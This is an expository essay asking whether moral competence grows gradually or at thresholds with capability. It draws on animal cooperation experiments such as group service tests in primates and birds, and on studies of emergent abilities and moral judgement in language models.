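# Does moral competence arrive gradually or in thresholds as minds become more capable?

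## The question, its terms, and what a threshold would look like

Moral competence is the ability to produce morally appropriate behaviour because of the morally relevant features of a situation. Biologists, psychologists and philosophers have long asked how this ability relates to general intelligence, and researchers who test AI systems now ask the same question. Does it grow steadily as minds become more capable, or appear only past some level? Two experiments on punishment show why this is hard to answer. In *Punishers Benefit From Third-Party Punishment in Fish* (2010), Raihani, Grutter and Bshary reported that male cleaner wrasse, finger-length reef fish that eat parasites off larger client fish, chase a female partner who cheats a client by biting it. Chimpanzees have brains thousands of times heavier, but in *No third-party punishment in chimpanzees* (2012), Riedl, Jensen and colleagues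 found that they did not punish a thief who had robbed another chimpanzee when given the means to do so.

If moral competence simply followed brain size, the fish should not be ahead of the chimpanzees. They may not be ahead, since a male that chases a cheat may only be protecting his next meal. Or perhaps brain size is a poor guide to what an animal can work out, or the chimpanzees could punish such a thief but had no reason to in that set-up.

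Behind the question is an old disagreement about whether human morality differs from the social instincts of other animals in degree or in kind. Charles Darwin held in 1871 that it differs in degree, though he thought that morality in the full sense evolved only in the human line, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026). Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian philosopher, holds that it differs in kind, because morality lies in judging what one ought to do and acting on that judgment. On this view, a creature that cannot ask itself whether to act on a motive is not moral, however sympathetic or helpful it is.

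Both positions treat morality as one thing, but researchers study helping, reciprocity, fairness, punishment and norm-following separately. These parts of morality need not develop along the same curve.

### Behaving well, having the right reasons, and being answerable

Moral performance means behaving in morally appropriate ways, for whatever reason. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from moral competence. The paper is about the AI systems behind today's chatbots, but the distinction applies to animals with little change. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author of the paper, gave an example of competence in the UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service. People frown on lying to a spouse, but usually not when the lie protects a surprise party. Nobody thinks a lie is more acceptable on a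 Monday than on a Tuesday. A competent judge's verdict therefore depends on whether the lie protects a surprise party, but not on the day of the week.

We can test this by varying something that matters morally and checking whether the behaviour changes, then varying something that doesn't and checking whether it stays the same. Oh and Demberg (2025) ran the second kind of test in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*. Relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed the answers of the language models they examined, and they concluded that earlier findings about such models' moral judgements did not hold up. A model with this weakness can still perform acceptably most of the time, but its competence is in doubt.

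Papers define moral competence differently, so comparing their headline results is risky. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. A mind can do that by luck, habit or training, so some of what counts as competence under this definition is only performance under the stricter one.

Animals raise the same difficulty, and nobody can ask them for their reasons. In a 1964 experiment, rhesus monkeys went without food after learning that taking it gave another monkey an electric shock. They may have cared about the other monkey or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they may have found its reaction to the shock more unpleasant than hunger. Both motives would produce the same behavior unless the situation changed, for instance if the first monkey still knew about the shock but no longer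 had to see or hear the other's reaction.

A being has moral agency if it can act for moral reasons and others can hold it responsible for what it does. An adult who robs a neighbour behaves badly and is fully answerable for it. A toddler who comforts a crying friend may act from real concern, but few people would hold the toddler answerable as they would an adult. A machine that returns lost coins does the right thing but has no reasons for doing it. Whether something behaves well, whether it does so for the right reasons, and whether others can hold it responsible are therefore separate questions, and a threshold in one need not appear in the others. People can even create a sharp boundary for responsibility. For example, the law may treat someone differently the day after a birthday, although nothing in that person's mind changed abruptly overnight.

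"Moral" in its descriptive sense also doesn't mean "good", since a community can learn and enforce a cruel code. The useful term for a community's code is "social norm", meaning a pattern of behaviour that members maintain by rewarding conformity or penalising deviation. This definition follows *Human and nonhuman norms* (Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra, 2024). The community can be as small as two friends. Everyone drinking water on a hot day is a pattern but not a norm, because people drink out of thirst and nobody needs to enforce it. Queuing at a bus stop is a norm, because people criticise those who push in.

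Andrews and colleagues distinguish the pattern from normative cognition, the mental processes by which an individual represents how things ought to be done. Normative cognition is one possible cause of the pattern among several. Their most extreme case is the Mormon cricket. These insects march in swarms, and a cricket that falls out of line risks being eaten by the others, which penalizes deviation. The three philosophers include the crickets deliberately, because a definition of norms that required human-like thought would settle whether animals have norms before anyone had studied them. But under such a permissive definition, finding a norm in a species reveals little about the competence of its members.

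### Measuring capability

Capability here means general cognitive capacity. Nobody can measure it directly, in animals or in machines, so researchers use stand-ins.

In animals, the usual proxies for capability are brain size and scores on problem-solving tasks. Brain size is a reasonably good proxy among related species. The review *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals* (2025) cites one comparison in which primate species with larger brains were better at holding back an impulsive response, and another in which relative brain size predicted problem-solving success across 39 carnivore species. But it calls the general hypothesis that brain size predicts cognitive ability highly controversial after decades of work.

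Brain size is an even less reliable measure when the species compared are distant relatives, because their brains can weigh about the same but contain very different numbers of neurons. Songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates do in brains of the same mass, according to *Bird brains* (2016). *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues, 2022) compares neuron counts across reptiles, birds and mammals. In an extreme case, a 90-kilogram Nile crocodile has about 83 million neurons in its brain, while a goldcrest, a bird of 4.5 grams, has about 164 million. Correcting brain size for body size still does not put capuchin monkeys and gorillas in the order that their cognitive abilities suggest, as *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes. The underlying measurements are also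 inconsistent. *Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size to test hypotheses* (Hooper, Brett and Thornton, 2022) checked measurements for more than a thousand bird species and found that brain and body sizes differ substantially between datasets.

Counting neurons is an improvement, though perhaps a smaller one than it first seemed. In *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) calculate that body size accounts for 78 to 82 per cent of the variation in forebrain neuron counts among mammals, which suggests that many of those neurons serve the body in some way. They call the link between neuron counts and cognitive performance noisy, and add that some small-brained fish match large-brained animals on some cognitive tasks. The cleaner wrasse is a good example of how little we can conclude from such numbers. In *Different ways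 of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes*, Estienne, Simion and colleagues (2024) report that its brain weighs about 35 milligrams and contains about 46 million cells of all types.

Task scores measure what an animal can do, but they also depend on how closely the task resembles its way of life. In *Adult Cleaner Wrasse Outperform Capuchin Monkeys, Chimpanzees and Orang-utans*, Salwiczek, Prétôt and colleagues (2012) offered animals two plates of identical food. The experimenters always left one plate in place but removed the other if the animal did not eat from it first, so an animal could get both meals only by starting with the removable plate. All six adult wrasse learned this within 100 trials, as did two of four chimpanzees, but no orang-utans or capuchins did. The task copies a problem that cleaner wrasse face every day: visiting clients swim off to another cleaner if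 they have to wait, while resident clients cannot. It would be absurd to treat the results as a ranking of general intelligence. Only one of the juvenile wrasse solved the task, which suggests that experience matters. Adults have around 2,000 interactions with clients a day, and *Relative Brain and Brain Part Sizes Provide Only Limited Evidence* (2015) suggests that so much practice, with a reward or penalty each time, might explain their skill without any special brain.

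Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, go further and object to the idea that species differ in the computing capacity of their "higher" brain parts. If they are right, "more capable" has a clear meaning only within a group of similar animals, or for a particular kind of problem. The question about moral competence would still make sense, but we would have to ask it separately for each group or kind of problem and expect several answers.

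For AI, the stand-ins for capability are a model's size (the number of adjustable values inside it), the amount of computation used to train it, and its scores on standard tests, or benchmarks. These numbers are exact, unlike an estimate of a gorilla's intelligence, but their meaning is less clear. Larger models have usually had more training text, and newer ones have usually had better text. Developers then train most models further by rewarding answers that people approve of, often with the direct aim of improving conduct. So if a large model behaves better than a small one, the reason may be its size, more text, or more training in how to behave.

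*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by pre-training loss instead of size. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of the first stage of its training. It combines the effects of model size and the quantity of training text in one number, but it leaves out later training, which may matter most for moral behaviour. Good benchmark scores may also reflect recall, because language models have been trained on the moral dilemmas that psychologists wrote for people and on the published commentary about them.

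### Four shapes

A graph can show how a moral ability, such as sharing fairly, changes with capability. If the ability arrives gradually, the line rises steadily. A threshold is a level of capability below which the ability is absent or negligible and above which it is present. The line may also be flat, because the ability depends on something else, such as an animal's way of life or a model's training. Or it may fall, because a cleverer animal might notice more often when it can cheat undetected, and cheat more.

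The shapes support different forecasts. If moral competence rises gradually, one can study weaker minds and extrapolate to stronger ones. That method fails if there is a threshold, because the behaviour of minds below it doesn't show where it is. If the line is flat, more capability brings no moral improvement by itself, and if it falls, more capability reduces moral competence. The wrasse and the chimpanzees, taken alone, would fit a flat or falling line, but two cases are too few to establish the shape.

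Darwin's and Korsgaard's views correspond only loosely to the gradual rise and the threshold. A difference of degree can be enormous, and it will look like a step if the slope is steep enough in one place. Small changes can also produce a difference of kind. For example, a child who comes to reflect on motives presumably does not acquire the whole capacity all at once.

Claiming a threshold also means claiming that the capacity is absent below it, which is hard to establish. National Geographic's *Unlike humans, chimpanzees only punish when they've been personally wronged* (2012) reported a caution from the primatologist Frans de Waal about the chimpanzee result, that a behaviour may fail to occur in an experiment for many reasons besides a missing capacity. If less capable animals all score zero, they may lack the capacity, they may have seen no point in using it, or the test may be too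 crude to detect small amounts of it.

Widely spaced data points can also make a steep climb look like a jump. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four hypothetical models of increasing size that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent on a task. Only models of intermediate size could show whether the score jumped or climbed steeply between the third and the fourth.

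### How smooth parts can make an abrupt whole

Performance can show a real and steep climb without a sudden change in the underlying abilities. Suppose that punishing a thief on someone else's behalf takes four abilities: noticing that the food changed hands, recognising who took it, grasping that it belonged to another, and acting despite the risk. If each works with probability $p$ on a given occasion, independently of the others, then the chance that all four work and the punishment succeeds is $p^4$.

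| Success rate of each ability ($p$) | Success at the whole task ($p^4$) | Chance of at least 8 successes in 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.06 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.0003 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

An animal whose four abilities each work half the time will manage the whole task about once in sixteen attempts, and an observer could easily conclude that it lacks the behaviour altogether. Success on the whole task climbs late. Raising all four abilities by one percentage point adds about half a point to it when each ability stands at 0.5, and almost three points when each stands at 0.9. No ability crosses a threshold anywhere in the table, and the abilities improve no faster at the end than at the beginning.

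The calculation assumes that the four abilities succeed or fail independently. If they succeed and fail together, so that an alert animal gets everything right and a distracted one gets everything wrong, the whole task succeeds as often as each part and the curve is not steep. The curve also depends on which ability lags. If the abilities are independent, with three at 0.97 and the fourth at 0.1, the whole task succeeds 9 per cent of the time, and that rate rises linearly as the fourth improves. If the lagging ability has a threshold of its own, as language might, the whole task has that threshold too, however smoothly the other abilities have grown.

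AI research offers some support for the multiplication. Okawa and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained image-generating models on an artificial task. Combined abilities emerged rapidly, closely matching the pattern of a simple model in which every component must be in place first. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, derive a similar result for language. In their theory, a model that does reasonably well on single skills must become ten times larger to do equally well on pairs of skills, and ten times larger again for sets of four. A behaviour that needs four skills would then require a model a hundred times larger than the single skills do.

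In actual training, models do not always learn simpler tasks before the tasks that combine them. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that 54 of 76 composite tasks emerged no earlier than their components, where emergence means reaching a fixed success rate of 80 per cent. The other 22 emerged before at least one component, which should not happen if a composite task strictly requires all of its components. Presumably the models sometimes found another route to the right answer. This possibility is a concern for moral tasks, because a model that reaches the right answer without using the morally relevant considerations performs well without being morally competent.

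Scoring can sharpen the curve further. Animal studies often count a subject as successful only if it reaches a set criterion. The last column of the table shows the chance of passing when the criterion is eight successes in ten trials. Between $p = 0.7$ and $p = 0.97$, success at the task rises less than fourfold, but the chance of passing rises from 3 in 10,000 to 9 in 10. If the study then reports only whether most members of each species passed, four species that improve step by step will appear as three failures followed by one pass.

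Awarding partial credit is the obvious remedy, and it does smooth some curves. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) shows that when language models unscramble words, their improvement looks sudden if only exact answers count, but steady at first if the score reflects how many corrections an answer needs. The same paper argues that the partial-credit score is a poor measure of progress because it tracks exact success badly. In addition problems, for example, a model that gives 2724 for 4237 + 5487 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Researchers still dispute how far scoring accounts for the sudden jumps reported in language models, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) describes three that persisted under partial credit.

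The right way to score moral behaviour depends on the purpose. Someone studying how an ability grows should give credit for near misses, such as a chimpanzee that moves towards the rope and then lets go, but a near miss doesn't help the victim of the theft. The underlying ability can rise gradually while its practical value arrives all at once, in which case it is correct to describe the ability as gradual and its value as having a threshold.

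### What living species cannot show

A long list of species provides less evidence than its length suggests, because related species may share traits inherited from a common ancestor. If chimpanzees and bonobos both inherited a habit this way, it evolved once and counts as one piece of evidence. The dataset of Kverková and colleagues contains 251 species, but their analysis found only four major shifts in how neuron numbers scale, over more than 300 million years. These shifts came with the appearance of mammals, birds, primates, and the large group of land birds that includes owls, songbirds and parrots. For studying the effects of a big increase in neurons, the dataset is therefore closer to four observations than to 251. Each shift also came with many other changes. Birds differ from reptiles in body temperature and flight as well as in neuron numbers, so any moral difference between the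 two groups would have several possible explanations.

Some statistical methods take the family tree into account, but they are not yet routine here. Caspar and colleagues knew of only one study that linked cognition to neuron numbers using both actual counts and such methods, and it dealt with birds finding new ways to feed.

The other limit is that only one species survives on the human side of the split from chimpanzees, which happened millions of years ago. The extinct species on that side, also called hominins, had brains that covered much of the range between an ape's and ours, and Neanderthals had some of the largest for their body size. We can estimate the size of a brain from a skull, but we can't tell whether its owner defended a neighbour's food.

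If third-party punishment, the punishing of a wrongdoer whose act did not harm the punisher, had risen evenly across ten hominin species from nothing to the human level, and only the last species had survived, we would now see none in other apes and the full level in humans. A threshold would produce the same pattern. Riedl and colleagues suggest that this kind of punishment might be a derived trait in the human lineage, meaning one that arose after the split from the other apes. That would place its origin within an interval of millions of years, during which it could have appeared in one step or gradually.

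Children fill part of the gap, since researchers can watch each child pass through the intermediate stages. But a four-year-old differs from an adult of a smaller-brained species, and grows up among adults who teach and correct. AI developers have an advantage in one respect, because they can train models of many sizes on the same text and add another wherever the curve looks suspiciously steep.

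## Unprompted helping across species

An animal can help another if it wants to benefit it and has some idea how. It doesn't need to know any rule or keep count of past favours. If either the wish to help or the know-how grew with general intelligence, cleverer species would help more.

Help often comes in response to a cry, a reaching hand or some other sign of need. Proactive prosociality is helping others without being asked and without direct gain. The two may have separate origins, since even in human children sharing, helping and comforting develop along different paths. Unprompted help is better evidence of a wish to benefit others, because the helper can't be acting just to stop someone's pestering.

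Some researchers expected unprompted helping to require a capable mind. One reading of *Chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members* (Silk, Brosnan and colleagues, 2005) was that such concern depends on abilities only humans have, such as working out what others want or know. Other teams then reported chimpanzees that did help. Kopp, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2024) note in *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* that findings conflict both across and within species. This is partly because of the tests. Marshall-Pescini, Dale and colleagues (2016) point out in *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* that some tests required animals to learn what rewards different tokens would bring, and that many experimenters never checked whether their animals had understood. An animal with a low score may have been indifferent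 or may have misunderstood the task.

### One easy test for fifteen primates

In *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014) gave the same simple test to 24 groups from 15 primate species. The species were two lemurs, seven New World monkeys, two macaques, two gibbons, chimpanzees and humans. The humans were 21 children aged four to seven from Zurich kindergartens, whose teachers stayed out of the room.

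In this "group service" test, a board rests on sloping rails outside the cage's wire mesh. An animal inside can pull the board closer by a handle, but the board slides away as soon as the animal lets go. The experimenter puts a treat in a bowl on the board, more than two arm's lengths from the handle, so the puller cannot reach it. The group gets the treat only if one animal leaves the spot nearest the food, pulls the handle and holds on until another has taken the treat. The whole group is present, and any member may pull or eat.

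The experiment had five phases:

1. The animals got used to the apparatus, with food freely in reach.
2. The experimenters handed out 35 treats one at a time and recorded how evenly the group members obtained them. This was the measure of social tolerance.
3. Each animal learned to pull the board for itself, with the bowl close to the handle, and had to succeed at least seven times.
4. Five test sessions alternated with five control sessions. Each had 70 regular trials, plus 14 in which the puller could get the food, to check that the animals still wanted it. In the control sessions the experimenter tapped the empty bowl with a stick. An animal that simply liked pulling would pull then too.
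5. Groups that had kept on delivering food faced a fine grid that stopped anyone from taking it, though they could still see and smell it. If they had been pulling to feed the others, they should now gradually stop.

A group's score was the percentage of trials in the last two test sessions in which food reached another animal, counting only deliveries by animals that pulled significantly more in test than in control sessions. The lion-tailed macaques and ruffed lemurs delivered nothing in those sessions, and the chimpanzees delivered in 12 per cent of trials. The lion tamarins, squirrel-sized monkeys from Brazil, delivered in 98.6 per cent of trials in their last regular session. Food passed between the two breeders more often than between other pairs, but when experimenters took the breeding female out for an extra session, the rest of the group still delivered in 90 per cent of trials.

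Burkart and colleagues then compared eight possible explanations, each in its own regression that allowed for the family tree. They ranked them by AICc, the Akaike Information Criterion corrected for small samples. This score measures how well a model fits and adds a penalty for complexity:

$$\text{AICc} = 2k - 2\ln L + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}$$

Here $L$ is the probability of the observed data under the best-fitting version of the model, $k$ is the number of quantities fitted to the data, and $n$ is the number of data points. A lower score is better. Only differences between models matter, and by a common rule of thumb, a model that scores more than 10 above the best one has practically no support.

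| Explanation | Gap to best model, without humans | Gap, with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Care of infants by non-mothers | 0 | 0 |
| Pair bonds | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Social tolerance | 18.4 | 20.8 |
| Brain size | 19.9 | 29.3 |
| Bonds between females | 20.5 | 24.3 |
| Cooperative hunting | 23.6 | 29.4 |
| Bonds between males | 23.8 | 29.4 |
| Groups that split and rejoin (a stand-in for inhibitory control) | 23.8 | 29.4 |

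Each model had one explanatory variable, so the penalty cancels out and the gaps reflect only how well the models fit. A gap of 19.9 makes the data about 21,000 times more probable under the infant-care model than under the brain-size model. In a simple regression on 14 species, the same gap means that the squared errors around the brain-size line are about four times as large as those around the infant-care line. This less dramatic comparison is probably the better one for so small a sample.

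Among the non-human primates, species with bigger brains helped slightly less. This shows little, because marmosets and tamarins have small brains and help a great deal, and brain size had no significant effect once a model included infant care. Even when the sample includes humans, who have the largest brains and are also very helpful, brain size predicts helping no better than cooperative hunting, which explained nothing. A sample of 15 species could still miss a modest effect of brain size in either direction, but not the strong positive effect that the question requires.

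Humans also fit the pattern. Burkart and colleagues fitted the line relating infant care to unprompted helping using only the other primates. Human children fell 0.85 standard deviations from that line, well within the ordinary scatter. If human helpfulness had needed a special human ability, the children might have scored far above the line.

### A motive that comes from childcare

Burkart and colleagues favour an explanation called the cooperative breeding hypothesis. In cooperatively breeding species, animals other than the parents help to raise the young. This works only if carers look for chances to feed and carry infants without waiting for a demand. Natural selection therefore favours animals that like providing for others, and this liking may extend from infants to other members of the group. Chimpanzee mothers raise their young largely alone, so chimpanzees never came under this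 selection pressure, however intelligent they became.

Under this hypothesis, the wish to help and the ability to help have separate causes. In *Cooperative Breeding and Human Cognitive Evolution*, Burkart, Hrdy and van Schaik proposed that our ancestors were distinctive because they gained the prosocial motives of cooperative breeders when they already had the cognitive abilities of apes. Chimpanzees have those abilities but much weaker prosocial motives than marmosets, which lack an ape's cognitive abilities.

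A marmoset may mean to help, or the sight of food in the bowl may set off a parental reflex. The difference bears on whether its behaviour is more than moral performance. In *Marmoset prosociality is intentional*, Burkart and van Schaik (2020) looked for the signs that researchers use to decide whether an ape's gesture is deliberate. Marmosets pulled more when group members could get to the food than when a barrier kept them away, and they held the board exactly until the other had taken the treat. In a related test with a single partner, helpful marmosets looked back at the partner if it didn't take the food they had pulled within its reach. Outside such experiments, adults give young marmosets more food when it is new to them or hard to extract, and they share more when no other adult is around to do it. Burkart and van Schaik accept that each of these signs has a simpler explanation, but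 argue that each needs a different one, while a single intention would explain them all. Their argument is fairly persuasive that marmosets intend to feed others, but it is weaker evidence that they understand why another's hunger matters.

### Objections to the explanation

The best-known critics are Thornton and McAuliffe, who started a published exchange with *Cognitive consequences of cooperative breeding?* (2015). In a follow-up, *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis* (2016), they and their colleagues object that the 2014 measure counts care by fathers as well as non-parents. Fathers help in many species that are not cooperative breeders, so the measure doesn't isolate help from non-parents. The critics also see no reason why helpers should need a new motive, since the hormones and infant signals that make parents care for young could do the same for helpers.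 Finally, they doubt that the experiment reflects anything marmosets do in nature. Wild marmosets and tamarins give food almost entirely to the young, usually after the young beg and often with some resistance, while reports of food passing between adults mostly describe theft by the dominant female.

These are good objections to the explanation, but they don't restore a link between helping and capability. Thornton and colleagues themselves stress that marmosets and tamarins have unusually small brains for their body mass. They mainly dispute a further claim, that cooperative breeding improves social cognition or leads to bigger brains, and they find no evidence for it in non-human primates.

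The 2014 sample also includes few independent cases of cooperative breeding. Apart from humans, every cooperative breeder in it came from one family, the marmosets and tamarins, as *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie* (2016) points out. These species may all have inherited their helpfulness from one ancestor, along with other traits such as small bodies and frequent twins. If so, the upper end of the line rests on only two evolutionary events, one in that ancestor and one in the human lineage.

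Recent work on macaques shows that helping can also arise without cooperative breeding. Long-tailed macaques have a steep dominance hierarchy and raise their young independently, so the cooperative breeding hypothesis predicts little helping. De Laat et al. (2025), in *Despotic long-tailed macaques benefit others in a group service paradigm*, gave three groups a rope-pulling version of the group service test. The monkeys delivered food significantly more often in the test than in two control conditions, and they preferred to feed relatives. Bhattacharjee, Zijlstra and colleagues (2026), in *Despotism promotes dyadic cooperation through enhanced interdependencies in non-human primate societies*, gave a group service test to nine groups from across the macaque genus. Only 49 of the 302 pairs they analysed passed any food, and those pairs were more often related or tolerant of each other at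 close quarters.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues explain this by interdependence, meaning that an animal helps those whose welfare affects its own. That may include everyone in a cooperatively breeding group, but only a sister and one or two allies in a strict hierarchy. The Japanese macaques in the 2014 experiment fit this idea. They delivered food only seven times in the last two sessions, and six of those deliveries involved the dominant female's young daughter. On this view, cooperative breeding is one of several routes to helpfulness. Macaque species differ in who depends on whom, and those differences need not match differences in intelligence.

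Bonobos are a further test, because they are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are and have a reputation for kindness. A rival theory, the self-domestication hypothesis, holds that selection against aggression made some species more tolerant and, as a by-product, more helpful. It predicts that bonobos will do well. *Adult bonobos show no prosociality* (Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2022) reports two tests of a group of 13 in a Belgian zoo. In the first, a bonobo chose between a tray that fed only itself and one that gave it the same food and also fed a neighbour. It picked the tray with food for both in 53 per cent of trials, against 49 per cent when a panel stopped the neighbour from reaching the food, a difference well within chance. All seven bonobos that made these choices had already shown that they understood the trays by picking the fuller one when they could eat from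 both sides.

The second was the group service test. Bonobos pulled the handle in 29 per cent of test trials, but the food reached another animal in only 8 of 350 trials, and never when an adult was pulling. The puller usually let go too soon. Perhaps the adults were checking how the apparatus worked and lost interest, or perhaps they disliked seeing another get a grape when they got none. Younger bonobos have helped in other experiments, and this was a single group, so the study can't settle how bonobos in general behave. But it weakens the case that an ape's intelligence or an easy-going temperament is enough to produce unprompted helping.

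### Crows and parrots

If cooperative breeding explains helping, the two should also occur together in animals that evolved cooperative breeding separately. Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues adapted the test for eight species of the crow family in *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* (2020). A bird that lands on one perch tips a seesaw, which brings food within reach of a second perch, and the first bird must stay in place while another eats. Brucks, Dam and colleagues did the same with four species of parrot in *Exploring the drivers of inter- and intraspecific differences in prosociality* (2025). The birds' results appear below beside those of the two apes.

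| Species | Cooperative breeder? | Trials in which food reached another |
|---|---|---|
| Eclectus parrot | Yes | 98% |
| Azure-winged magpie | Yes | 98% and 64% (two groups) |
| Blue-headed macaw | No | 94% |
| Galah (a cockatoo) | No | 78% |
| New Caledonian crow | Probably not | 70% and 0% (two groups) |
| Carrion crow | Yes | 57% |
| Eurasian jackdaw | No | 33% |
| African grey parrot | No | 25% |
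| Common raven | No | 21% |
| Large-billed crow | No | 16% |
| Chimpanzee | No | 12% |
| Bonobo | No | 2% |
| Rook | No | 2% |
| Siberian jay | No | 0% and 0% (two groups) |

All three cooperative breeders are in the top half, but so are several species that don't breed cooperatively. The order has little to do with intelligence. Ravens, rooks and African greys are among the birds best known for intelligence, and the apes have far larger brains than any of these birds. Ravens also did poorly in a different test. *Subadult ravens generally don't transfer valuable tokens to conspecifics* (2015) reports that they rarely handed a useful token to another raven when they stood to gain nothing.

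The detailed results only partly fit the hypothesis. In the crow family, cooperative breeding was associated with more helping only among females, while males helped more in species that nest in colonies. Among the parrots, the colonial species landed on the perch less often than the others. The crow-family result is also not very robust, because a model with no explanatory variables did about as well once Horn and colleagues left out the jackdaws.

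A single group is also weak evidence about a species. Of the two groups of New Caledonian crows, the one with three birds scored 70 per cent and the one with two scored 0. When Brucks and colleagues repeated the parrot test after a break of two to ten weeks, the African greys rose from 25 to 82.5 per cent and the galahs fell from 78 to 47 per cent, reversing their order. The parrot figures may be inflated compared with the corvid ones because they count every delivery, including those by birds that landed just as readily when no other bird could benefit. Some of the help may also have been prompted, since another bird was already waiting at the food in nine out of ten of the macaws' deliveries, whereas the eclectus parrots always landed first.

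In an experiment with parrots, every sixth trial gave the perching bird food for itself. Two eclectus parrots and two galahs learned to hop on to the perch repeatedly, which brought their own reward sooner in the control sessions. Without the two eclectus parrots, the species' delivery rate over all sessions drops from 99 to 49 per cent. In such cases, more intelligence produces more apparent helping without more goodwill.

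### When another animal is in distress

Capability might matter more for help that depends on understanding another's predicament. In targeted helping tests, an animal can solve a problem that another can't solve alone, for instance by passing it a tool. Verspeek and colleagues note that sustained targeted helping has been found only in animals with some skill at taking another's perspective, such as great apes, dolphins and elephants. This could indicate a threshold, but the list also depends on which species researchers have chosen to test.

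In 2011, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues put one rat in a small restrainer with a door that another rat could open from outside. *Exploring rodent prosociality* (2025) describes the many experiments that followed. Most rats learn to free the trapped animal and keep doing it. A rat's brain weighs about two grams, so if these are acts of concern for another, then concern does not require a large brain.

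The free rat may have less flattering reasons for opening the door. It may want company, or it may find the other's distress unpleasant and want to end it, just as the hungry rhesus monkeys in the 1964 experiment may have been sparing themselves. *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Individual Variability in Rat Helping Behavior* (2025) offers evidence on the first explanation. About 30 per cent of rats never open the door, and those that do are more sociable both before and after they learn to, which is consistent with wanting company. But when the experimenters suppressed brain cells that produce oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, the rats became less sociable and still opened the door about as often as before. A wish for company is therefore unlikely to be their only reason. The second explanation is harder to exclude, because any rat that cares about another's distress presumably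 also finds it unpleasant.

Some rats never open the door, though they belong to the same species as the rats that do and have brains of the same size. Differences in general capability between species therefore cannot explain why some rats open it and others don't.

### Willing and able

The mixed record makes more sense if helping requires both a motive and an ability. Suppose an animal wants to help on a fraction $m$ of occasions and, independently, can work out how on a fraction $a$. It will then help on a fraction $m \times a$. An animal that usually wants to help but rarely works out how ($m = 0.9$, $a = 0.1$) helps 9 per cent of the time, and so does one that usually works out how but rarely wants to ($m = 0.1$, $a = 0.9$). A test that is hard to understand can't distinguish the two. After training, the group service test is easy enough that $a$ is close to 1 for every animal that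 passes, so the remaining differences in helping are mostly differences in $m$.

Among animals able to learn the task, unprompted helping appears to have little relation to how capable a species is. It is most common in marmosets and tamarins, humans, azure-winged magpies and some parrots. The last common ancestor of these mammals and birds lived more than 300 million years ago, and most of their living relatives help much less, so the trait probably evolved several times independently, which biologists call convergence. An animal must have some minimum ability to learn that a handle can deliver food to another animal, but marmosets are already above any such threshold.

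Greater capability does let a willing helper do more. A marmoset can hold a board for its neighbour, while a person can send money to a stranger on another continent. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* (Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues, 2025) argues that in our own lineage the motive to help came first. On this account, our ancestors began to share childcare early, and the extra help let mothers raise slow-growing, large-brained children and still have enough of them. If this is right, unprompted helping was in place before much of the growth of the human brain and helped make that growth possible.

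## Reciprocity, self-control and patience

Reciprocity, which biologists call reciprocal altruism, means taking turns making sacrifices to help each other. The partners need not be related, and whoever helps first loses out unless the other helps in return. An animal that reciprocates apparently has to recognise its partners, remember what each one did, and give up something now for a larger return later. These demands are cognitive, whereas unprompted helping seems to depend more on motive than on intelligence. If capability limits any part of cooperation, it is plausibly reciprocity.

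### The demands of returning a favour

Robert Trivers, who introduced the idea of reciprocity in 1971, listed conditions for it that look easy to meet: help that takes little from the giver and benefits the recipient a lot, repeated meetings, and an ability to detect cheats. Yet researchers had little firm evidence of reciprocity in animals other than humans. Stevens and Hauser (2004), in *Why be nice?*, argued that it is too cognitively demanding for most animals, and perhaps for all except humans. They focused on patience, counting and memory.

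Animals value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. A common formula for this is

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

where $A$ is the size of the reward, $D$ is the delay, $k$ is how steeply the animal discounts the future, and $V$ is what the reward is worth to it now. The reward loses half its value when $D = 1/k$. With the values of $k$ that Stevens and Hauser collected, this takes about 1.5 seconds for a pigeon, 6 seconds for a rat and 6 years for a human. The gap is partly an artefact, because the animals were waiting for food and the humans for money. But if a pigeon's patience is anything like this in the wild, a favour that another bird will return tomorrow is worth almost nothing to it.

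Counting matters when partners try to exchange equal amounts. A rat that must press a lever four times for food usually gets it right, but if it must press 24 times, it often stops anywhere between 20 and 30. Rhesus monkeys reliably choose the larger of two small numbers of food items, but above four they have trouble unless the difference is large. Such animals could return one banana for another, but in larger exchanges they might not notice if a partner gave back too little. Memory matters too, because each new partner adds favours given and owed to keep track of, and a long delay gives both sides time to forget.

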